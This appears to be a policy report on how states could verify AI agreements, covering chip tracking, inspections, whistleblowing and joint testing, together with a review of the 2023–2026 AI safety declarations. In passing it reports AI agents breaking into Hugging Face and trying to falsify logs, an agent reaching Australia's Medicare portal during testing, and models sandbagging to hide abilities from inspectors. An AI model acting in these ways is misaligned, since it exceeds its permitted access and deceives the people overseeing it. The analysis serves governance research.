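Showing that nothing is missing from a declaration is harder than confirming what is in it. Nuclear negotiators had the same problem. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, American and Soviet disagreement over a complete nuclear test ban came down to how many inspections a year each side would allow. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three. That summer they left underground tests out of their treaty, because these were the hardest to tell from earthquakes at a distance.

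The evidence available for AI depends on the promise.

| Promise | What would show compliance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit large training runs | A count of chips, and records of what large data centres computed | Hidden chips; more efficient training methods |
| Test models before release | Results that outsiders can reproduce, and proof that the developer released the model it tested | Models that a company uses only internally |
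| Keep people in control of certain decisions | System designs, written procedures, exercises, interviews with operators | Someone can change the software after the inspectors leave |
| Report serious incidents | Computer logs, staff accounts, the victim's own records | Silence may mean safety or concealment |

A developer can use a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a model's files that changes if anyone alters them, to prove which model it tested. There is no comparable way to prove that a human is in control. An inspector may watch an officer approve a strike in an exercise, but cannot know whether the officer would have time to think in a war. The promise about military decisions that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would therefore be very hard to check.

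Evidence that a state followed a rule does not show that the rule made anyone safer. Baker and colleagues stress that a model could still be dangerous even if a government proved that it used less than a certain amount of computation or scored below a certain level on a test.

### Counting chips and what they do

Most proposals start with advanced chips because training a frontier model takes thousands of them, and chips are harder to hide than data or algorithms. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. About 3,200 of them would take 90 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold for systemic risk.

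Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue safely. It would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach that limit, so small groups of chips could do little alone. But inspectors would have to find many thousands of small sites as well as a few dozen huge ones.

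Nobody has a complete register of advanced chips. A bill in the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have location tracking. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee passed it in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version. In November Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third such action he had authorised that year, according to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*. If the US government does not know where its own exported chips went, an international register would be missing an unknown number of chips from the start.

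China may also object to the tracking itself. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. Nvidia said its chips had no backdoors.

Inspectors who know where chips are would still need records of what they compute. A data centre could declare each large job, and inspectors could compare the total with the most its chips could have done. But at a large data centre, as at a plutonium plant, a small margin of error could hide a serious violation. A site with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If inspectors could account for them only to within 5%, they could miss about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for a secret training run above the European threshold.

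Inspectors could also ask a developer to save copies of its model at regular points during training. They could then repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether the results match the saved copies. This would catch a developer that invented its records, unless it had designed the data and code to fool the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved research problem.

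### Inspectors, evaluators and staff

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and cables, and look for unexplained equipment. They cannot see what the chips are computing, so they would still need records of it. Physical inspection is probably most useful for confirming that a site is idle or that nobody has moved its chips.

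Outside evaluators examine the models. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 says each should work with an independent auditor. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. A foreign government would learn little from either result unless it knew what the auditor had seen and who had paid for the audit.

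Whistleblowers can expose broken promises without any new technology. Suppose 200 people know about a secret training run, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. That chance falls to 18% if only 20 people know, or if fear of prison cuts each of the 200 people's chance of reporting to 0.1%. Because that fear is probably stronger in China, whistleblowing is likely to expose more American violations than Chinese ones, and Washington would have reason to ask for something else in return. Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect whistleblowers from their own state, but a foreign government can do little for an employee who has already been arrested.

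### What is ready

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle answer all four questions. They relied on published research and 18 expert interviews, so their judgements about readiness are informed opinion, not trial results.

| Layer | How it would work | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip runs only approved software and keeps signed records of its work | Partly built; existing versions are probably hackable |
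| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Mostly on paper |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements give an estimate of total computing, to compare with declarations | Sensors exist, but the full method is on paper |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Ready; effectiveness unclear |
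| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, satellites and intercepted messages | In use; hard for others to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have all six layers, but expect that cheaters can get round the three technical ones until research makes substantial progress. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare agreements instead of verification methods. They judge that states could already verify a project to pool resources, but not yet rules on computing in data centres. They think that with five years of serious effort, states could check those rules and might be able to check a system for detecting AI emergencies, but expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then.

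Harack and colleagues reach these conclusions under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work. Their plan for data centres would need special monitoring hardware at each site and a separate data centre, verified by all parties, where the parties could run tests without exposing each other's secrets, but neither has been built. The five-year timeline also depends on governments making the effort, so the date gets later each year they do not.

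The cost is even less certain, because nobody has built such a system. Coe and Vaynman consider the cost of weapons inspections typically negligible compared with that of an arms race. AI inspections could be cheap too, but new hardware might not be. Repeating 2% of a training run that used $500 million of computing would cost about $10 million. Replacing 100,000 insecure chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Governments will therefore probably prefer equipment they can add to existing chips, even if it is less reliable.

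Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a team of Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they divide verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They say the methods vary in maturity and call for more research and testing before the two countries choose among them.

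These verification studies are less independent of each other than they may seem. Miles Brundage helped write both Baker's paper and Harack's report, and Aaron Scher contributed to Harack's report and to both proposals from his institute. Many of the researchers also want international agreements, so trials by engineers paid to defeat the verification systems would be more convincing than another review.

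### Why three checks may amount to one

Imperfect checks can still deter cheating if there are enough of them. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating and loses 5 if caught. With one check that catches cheating 40% of the time, the expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2, which is less than the gain, so the state still benefits from cheating. Two independent checks of this kind would both miss it with probability 0.6² = 0.36, so together they catch it 64% of the time. That raises the expected loss to 3.2, just enough to outweigh the gain. A third check raises the detection rate to 78.4% and the expected loss to 3.92.

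Now suppose all three checks cover only declared data centres, and half of all cheating happens at secret sites. Each check catches 80% of the cheating at declared centres and none at secret sites, so it still catches 40% overall. But together the three catch only 0.5 × (1 − 0.2³), or 49.6%, of cheating. The expected loss from being caught falls to 2.48, so cheating is worthwhile again.

A state that understood these checks would cheat only at secret sites, where the checks would never catch it. Baker and colleagues likewise argue that a cheater will exploit whichever of their four questions inspectors are worst at answering, so a system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. They add that a state might commit several small violations, each below the limit for its own check, that together amount to a large one. To prevent this, they suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall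 limit.

The claim that the six layers are "largely independent" seems optimistic. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on whether staff are afraid to talk. Methods that analyse data from taps or sensors may need the same trusted computers, so a flaw in those computers would affect both. An AI system could also weaken several checks at once by falsifying logs, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do.

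More checks also produce more false alarms. If each of the three independent checks wrongly flags an honest state 5% of the time, at least one will do so 14% of the time. If only 5% of states cheat, a state that sets off an alarm has a 22% chance of being a cheater, so punishing it on that evidence would usually mean punishing an honest state. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, and later demands for a temporary pause or partial penalties. This is sensible, but it gives a cheating state more time before it faces any penalty.

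### When inspections reveal too much

States often refuse inspections that could make a beneficial agreement possible. Coe and Vaynman explain that an arms control deal has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that a rival could use the information against it, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

They set this out in a model in which one state might arm in secret and another tries to find out. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let G be the gain from success, k the cost of the attempt, and S the extra value that both sides together get from having a deal. If we ignore the small discount for time between periods, a deal without inspections is possible when

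[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the cheater's expected loss, since either success or detection ends the deal, and the right side is its expected gain. If λ is 0.1, S is 2, G is 10 and k is 0.2, the deal needs τ to be at least 1/3. If spies and satellites would detect only 20% of attempts, the states would need inspectors, who might also find targets for an attack or recruit agents inside the government. If what they learn gives the inspecting side a large enough advantage, the other side is safer without a deal.

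In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Saddam may also have wanted Iran to think he still had them. The resulting doubts about whether Iraq had disarmed contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept general arms limits without inspections. The naval treaties of that period succeeded partly because spies could count large warships. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

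AI inspections would expose at least as much. An inspector who copied a frontier model would have the product itself, and one who learned how a military system worked might find out how to deceive it. A list of data centres would also give an attacker targets, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

The proposed solution is to have a computer inspect the model. Under Confidential Computing, a security feature that some chips already have, both sides approve a test program, the developer supplies its model in encrypted form, and only the result comes out. The tester could not steal the model this way, because a thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with a trillion parameters may occupy about 16 trillion. But even a single result can be a secret, for instance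 if it shows that a model can break into a certain kind of military network. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group. That experience is useful, but Anthropic had little reason to fear the British government, and China would have much more reason to fear an American test.

Domestic politics may also affect what states will accept. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from events such as a change of leader can lead rivals to an agreement. States that had relied on informal understandings choose light monitoring as a precaution, and those that had expected deception take a chance on intensive inspections. On this view, governments should have inspection methods ready before such an opportunity comes.

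### When civilian and military uses look alike

A technology with both military and civilian uses is harder to inspect for two reasons, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception*. Inspectors need to see more when the military uses are hard to tell from the civilian ones, and what they see is more likely to include other secrets when armies and the economy depend widely on the technology.

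A study of 24 technologies found a "dead zone" where both problems occur together. Five technologies fell into it for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. States reached almost no arms control agreements on these, except for the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems.

Space technology shows how a technology can move into the dead zone. In the 1960s, American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from weapons fairly well. By the late 1970s, the same manoeuvre could bring a spacecraft alongside a satellite to repair it or to destroy it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites. The Soviet Union wanted any ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three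 rounds of talks failed. The two countries reached agreements on long-range missiles in the same period, partly because military missiles had come to look and operate differently from space rockets.

Nuclear technology is hard to classify as civilian or military, but it has few uses, so inspecting a power plant reveals little about a state's other military capabilities. Vaynman and Volpe consider this a main reason why states accepted IAEA safeguards. They predict that AI will fall in the "dead zone", where a technology is hard to classify and so widely used that inspections would reveal too much. They therefore expect controls on military AI to face insurmountable obstacles.

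Their evidence is stronger for the general pattern than for this prediction. They classified the technologies themselves, relations between the rivals changed at the same time as the technology, and the conclusion about AI extends the theory to a future case. A rule on all training runs above a certain size would also avoid one of the problems they identify, since inspectors would not need to know whether a model was for a hospital or an army. But the rule would have to cover military data centres, because a state could otherwise move a forbidden project onto a military base, and those data centres are where inspectors would learn the most about a state's military.

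Vaynman and Volpe suggest managing what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess. For AI, this would mean rules against attacking power grids or hospitals, since victims can observe such attacks. The weakness is that detection comes after the damage, which may be too late if a model escapes human control.

### Practising on the same models

Some friendly governments have begun learning to test AI together. In November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,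 with Britain as coordinator.

Its first exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. Testers measured its general knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when asked about a text. According to NIST, the American standards agency, they also ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot from Singapore and Inspect from Britain, and discussed how small differences in method had affected the results.

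Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Testers tried to get two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, to give harmful answers in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay and Telugu. The models' safeguards varied between languages and types of harm. So did the reliability of the scoring, because people and the AI systems used as judges sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe.

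The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) says its AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The testers used both open and closed models, but focused on how to test agents rather than which model did best. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does not list the United States among the participants.

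Disagreements over method would matter much more if a treaty depended on a score. Suppose two institutes each test the same model on 100 tasks, and it has a 50% chance of succeeding at any given task. Luck alone could easily make their results differ by up to 14 percentage points. If a treaty delayed the release of models that scored above 55%, one institute might approve the model and the other reject it, and each government might suspect the other of cheating. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would make such differences easier to explain.

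The partners in the joint tests also wanted accurate results, but a government under inspection might want its model to score badly. It could train the model to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or give inspectors a weaker version. The institutes' exercises therefore help more with measuring what models can do than with catching governments that cheat.

The United States and the Soviet Union practised checking each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which Bucknall and colleagues cite. Each side used its own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped settle a dispute over how to check a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. For AI, American and Chinese engineers could build a small data centre, use it only for models that are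 already public, and take turns trying to cheat.

### What still needs trust

Even a reliable check deters cheating only if someone acts on the result. In the example with three independent checks, the penalty for being caught was 5 and the expected penalty for cheating was 3.92. If the cheater thinks there is only a 70% chance that its partner will impose the penalty, the expected penalty falls to about 2.74, less than the gain of 3 from cheating. Governments may hesitate to punish a violation because they need the violator's trade or fear losing the rest of the agreement. They can learn through verification that a rival cheated, but each still has to judge what the others would do about it.

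Both sides also have to trust the equipment. An American chip that reports on its own work will not reassure Beijing unless Chinese engineers can examine its design, and Nvidia would not want to show them everything. Washington would have the same concern about Chinese chips. A shared design that both sides have inspected would reduce the problem, but each would still need to know that the chips in the data centre match it.

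Most of these checks will miss small amounts of computing. Baker and colleagues focus on computing that uses thousands of chips for months, so a stolen or downloaded model running on a few chips could go unnoticed. They also doubt that any limit can hold indefinitely, because chips and training methods keep improving. In their view, verification can give governments time to understand a new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. A state that accepts such a limit must believe that its rival will use the time in the same way, because inspectors cannot check what a government plans to do when the limit ends.

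## What states have promised on AI safety, and what followed

Between November 2023 and November 2026, governments issued six main sets of promises on AI, some of them alongside companies. None is legally binding, and they contain little that an inspector could check.

| Text | Signatories | Notable absentees | Strongest commitment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | Support an international network of research on frontier AI safety | Another meeting in 2024 |
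| Seoul texts, 21–22 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; 16 companies, later 20 | China, from both government texts | Companies will not develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they set | Companies publish safety frameworks by the next summit |
| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, United Kingdom | Start a platform for AI in the public interest | Later conferences |
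| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and knowledge | Later summits |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, United Kingdom, France | A demand for mandatory testing before release | None; open to new endorsements |
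| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Developers will build ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Published test findings, with no deadline |

Counts for the two latest texts vary because the lists changed. The launch version of the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

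The Prime Minister of Canada's version of the Paris Declaration, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), first listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, the numbers that BetaKit and other outlets reported. The list that the Dutch government published on 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, and does not mention the civil society groups. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the matters on which participants wanted quick results. The word appears nowhere else in the declaration, so participants have not promised to verify anything specific.

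### Broad texts and detailed ones

The Bletchley Declaration could be broad because it required little of its signatories. They accepted that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to study the risks and meet again. The United States and China had not said this together before, but neither had to change anything at home.

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of mostly Western governments, without China, made a more specific agreement with leading companies that governments should help test powerful models before release. China attended the Seoul summit but likewise signed neither government text. The most demanding promises at Seoul came from companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.

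In February 2025 the French hosts of the AI Action Summit widened both the membership and the range of topics. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes a shift from an exclusive focus on safety to a focus on adopting AI. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries, including China, backed the resulting statement. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about access to AI, jobs and energy use. On safety, it praises the two earlier summits and notes the companies' voluntary commitments.

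The New Delhi Declaration had even more signatories, and secure AI was only one of its seven themes. The United States signed it, although Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions were compatible because everything in the declaration was voluntary. Bletchley and New Delhi are the only two of the six that both the United States and China have signed, and neither limits AI, sets a deadline for developers or requires reporting.

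The leaders behind the Call for Control asked for much more, including shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain capabilities. Most of these measures, however, are requests to others. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement neither creates the institution nor specifies which capabilities would matter. The governments that signed could have made testing mandatory in their own countries, although few have a frontier developer to test.

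Nine governments signed the Paris Declaration, against 28 for Bletchley. Its detailed promises may have put states off, but the difference may also reflect who attended the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron's meeting brought together leaders from Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, along with the US Treasury Secretary. All eight of those countries signed with France. Fifteen of the 20 countries in the Call for Control, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, are missing from the Dutch list of signatories, but their leaders were not at the meeting either. Some may still join, since the declaration remains open.

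The United States is a better test, because Bessent took part but his government did not sign. But it is only one case, and the six texts also differ in their hosts and subjects. The American president also changed between Seoul and the first Paris summit, which probably matters more than any difference in wording.

Company membership also shrank. Only five of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list for Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The list includes no Chinese companies. Google and Meta are also absent, though both had signed the White House accord six weeks earlier, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, that accord does not go much further than what frontier companies had already promised. It also leaves out foreign governments.

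### Why London and Washington refused in 2025

The United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit, declined to sign the February 2025 statement. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a spokesperson said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The government agreed with much of the rest. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, reporting for Reuters, quote a blunter explanation that Britain would only join initiatives "in the UK's national interest".

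The United States gave no formal reason at the time for rejecting the Paris summit agreement, but Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit came closest to one. He warned of "excessive regulation", DW (2025) reports, and told delegates that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* treats the British and American refusals as signs of a growing transatlantic rift over regulation, but Britain's stated objection was that the agreement had too little on security and governance, while Vance wanted less regulation.

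Some critics suspected that Britain was just following the Americans, which the British government denied. Its later conduct gives the denial some support. In November 2026, without waiting for the United States, it signed a text that covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. But Britain had a different prime minister by then, Andy Burnham. It also continued to cooperate with the United States. Six days later, Britain and Japan joined a US-led declaration on AI supply chains, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

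### What the Paris Declaration commits its signatories to do

The signatories of the Paris Declaration deliberately "commit" to some things and only "recognize" the value of others. The difference is easy to miss in a summary.

| Subject | Verb | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | "committed to establishing" | When, and who will write it |
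| Publication of test findings | "agree to publish" | Which findings count as sensitive and stay secret |
| National safety standards | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | What happens where no authority has set any |
| Independent evaluation | Developers "commit" to support it | When it is "appropriate and proportionate" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers "commit to implement" them | When a developer must use them |
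| Liability for large-scale damage, including across borders | Policy makers "recognize the need" for clear laws | Whether any law will change |
| People removing safeguards from downloadable models | Developers "acknowledge the risk" | What they will do about it |
| Incident alerts | "committed to" early warning in general, but only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements | Who must warn whom, and how soon |
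| Protected reporting by staff | Policy makers "commit to offer" confidential channels | Staff in countries that have not signed |

Press accounts have made some of these promises sound firmer than they are. ABC Color, summarising a French communiqué, says policy makers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, but in the declaration they only recognise that laws need to clarify this. BetaKit says companies committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, but they committed only to having the means to do so.

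The shutdown promise is still the most useful part because it covers internal tests like the one in which an agent entered Australia's Medicare portal. OpenAI has now promised a way to stop such a system. Inspectors could check this fairly easily by asking a developer to stop a training run while they watch, but this would not show that the developer would act in time, or at all if a competitor were close behind.

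The promise on incident alerts would have helped Australia less. Signatories only recognize the value of shared incident categories, timely information and exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". OpenAI could again take 30 days to report a breach and email a public mailbox without violating its commitment.

Whistleblower channels show how much the missing governments matter. OpenAI and Anthropic employ most of their researchers in the United States. A British or French office could receive an American employee's report in confidence, but it could not stop a California employer from firing the employee.

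Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. On risk limits, the declaration is weaker than the Seoul commitments. Companies promised in Seoul to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable and to stop if they could not stay below them, while in Paris they promised to disclose known risks and to be able to stop. A text with fewer signatories is therefore not always deeper in Downs's sense.

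Its supporters can reply that limits would belong in the common framework. They may be right, but the signatories set no date for the framework and may not agree on much. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. It adds that Burnham wants to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would at least give governments a chance to ask what has happened to the framework.

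Three days after Paris, the British and Norwegian AI ministers signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Their countries' AI institutes are to share good practice in testing and knowledge of what advanced models can do. The Paris signatories had this kind of cooperation in mind, but the ministers do not mention Paris. They present the statement as an extension of a 2024 partnership, so they would quite possibly have signed it without Paris.

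### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are the easiest of these promises to assess because companies accepted a deadline. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, explaining how it identifies severe risks and what it will do about them.

In March 2025, the research organisation METR counted 12 published frameworks, all from companies on the Seoul list. The list had grown to 20 companies by then, so 60% had published one, some only in draft. xAI published a draft that February and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

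The count overstates the effect of the pledge because three of the companies had already published their policies. Anthropic did so in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit and perhaps with the summit in mind. Of the other 17 companies, nine (53%) published a framework after promising to.

Some of the nine companies that published frameworks in the ten months after Seoul would probably have done so without the pledge, since customers, investors and regulators were asking similar questions. Three frameworks had appeared in the eight months before Seoul. At that rate, about four more would have followed in the next ten months, which suggests that the pledge produced about five of the nine. This estimate is crude, because interest in AI safety was growing and the first three companies were unusual. The timing is better evidence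 that the pledge had an effect. Most of the nine frameworks came out in February 2025, within days of the deadline, and it is hard to see why so many companies would otherwise have chosen the same fortnight.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies find, analyse and reduce risks, and who is responsible for doing so. Scores ranged from only 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Almost none of the companies quantified how much risk they would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make them pause development.

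These scores are for documents, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. The criteria are also stricter than the Seoul text, which let each company choose its own thresholds, so a company could keep its Seoul promise to publish and still score 8%. The researchers work at SaferAI, a French organisation that wants stronger risk management and whose director endorsed the first version of the Paris Declaration. The scores are still useful because the method is public, but an assessor with other priorities might weight the criteria differently.

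*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader study of company conduct, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight promises to the Biden administration. Fifteen made the promises in 2023 and Apple did so in 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average of 17%. Some may protect their weights better than their scores suggest, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. Outsiders cannot tell which companies do, and the researchers recommend that future pledges require companies to show how they are meeting them.

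Neither study can show whether the promises made models safer. That would require comparing companies that signed with similar companies that did not, and almost every leading Western developer signed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did not sign and had published no comparable framework when METR made its count, but it differed from the signatories in many other ways. The question has become harder to answer since 2025 because the European code of practice and California's law now call for similar documents, so a company that publishes a framework today may be doing so to obey the law.

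The frameworks may have had their largest effect through those laws. Legislators could point to documents that leading companies had already written, so those companies could not easily call the idea unworkable. On this view, the pledge succeeded by making regulation easier to pass, as defenders of soft law would expect. Many scientists do not want to wait for the same process to happen internationally. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes an open letter of 13 October in which scientists from 34 countries argue that voluntary commitments are not enough and ask for a body to oversee how developers contain models capable of cyberattacks.

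### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct that October, with 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting their limitations.

The code had no reporting system for more than a year. In February 2025 the OECD opened one, a questionnaire covering seven themes, including risk assessment, security and incident management. It published the first answers that April, and by the autumn it had analysed reports from 20 organisations. These included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but most of the others do not build frontier models, and none is a Chinese developer.

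The Hiroshima reports let readers compare answers to the same questions, which the Seoul frameworks do not. But the OECD publishes what organisations say about themselves without checking it, so a company that tests its models badly can describe its testing in the same words as one that tests them well. ICAO's auditors, by contrast, visit an aviation regulator before giving it a score. The reports do show that some companies will answer a standard questionnaire when governments ask, and a later scheme could add inspections to the same questions. They are weaker evidence that companies changed their behaviour, because the larger ones were already publishing much of this information.

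### The institutes, and access to models

New institutions are the most visible result of the summits. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the Bletchley meeting, and Japan, South Korea, Canada and others followed within about 15 months. At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to connect the institutes, which led to the international network whose joint tests are described above.

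The summits clearly affected the timing. But Britain had already created a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in the spring of 2023, and its institute grew out of that. The American institute came from an executive order that President Biden signed two days before Bletchley. Both governments would probably have created a similar body without the summits. The case that the summits made a difference is stronger for countries that had no such plans, and for the network, which no government could have created alone.

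An institute can evaluate only the models that companies give it access to. At Bletchley, companies agreed to testing before release, but they kept that promise late and only in part. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had not yet given the British institute access to models before release. By the end of the year, the British and American institutes had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before launch.

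Governments themselves then obstructed this cooperation. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At some point after that, the Trump administration stopped American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October 2026, according to the report on the scientists' letter. The companies were apparently willing to share their models with a close ally that was willing to test them, but the American government could still block an arrangement that an earlier administration had supported. British officials assessing the next promise of access would have to consider American politics as well as the company's good faith.

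### The binding convention

Unlike all these texts, the Council of Europe's convention on AI legally binds the states that ratify it. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, and later signatories include Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. China took no part in the negotiations.

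The convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers AI safety only where an AI system might harm one of these. Each party must have a way to assess and reduce such risks, give people who are harmed a remedy, and consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium. Parties report to a conference of all members within two years of joining and regularly after that. Each must also maintain an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. None of the six declarations has an equivalent.

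The convention's exemptions are wide. Besides defence and national security, parties may leave out research and development on systems that nobody can use yet. The research exemption does not extend to testing that could interfere with human rights, a limit that might well have applied to an agent that reached non-public files in a health system. The treatment of companies is looser still. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private firms acting for them, but for all other firms it can either apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures". Negotiators included that choice largely to keep the United States' support. A government could therefore join without putting any new duty on a frontier developer.

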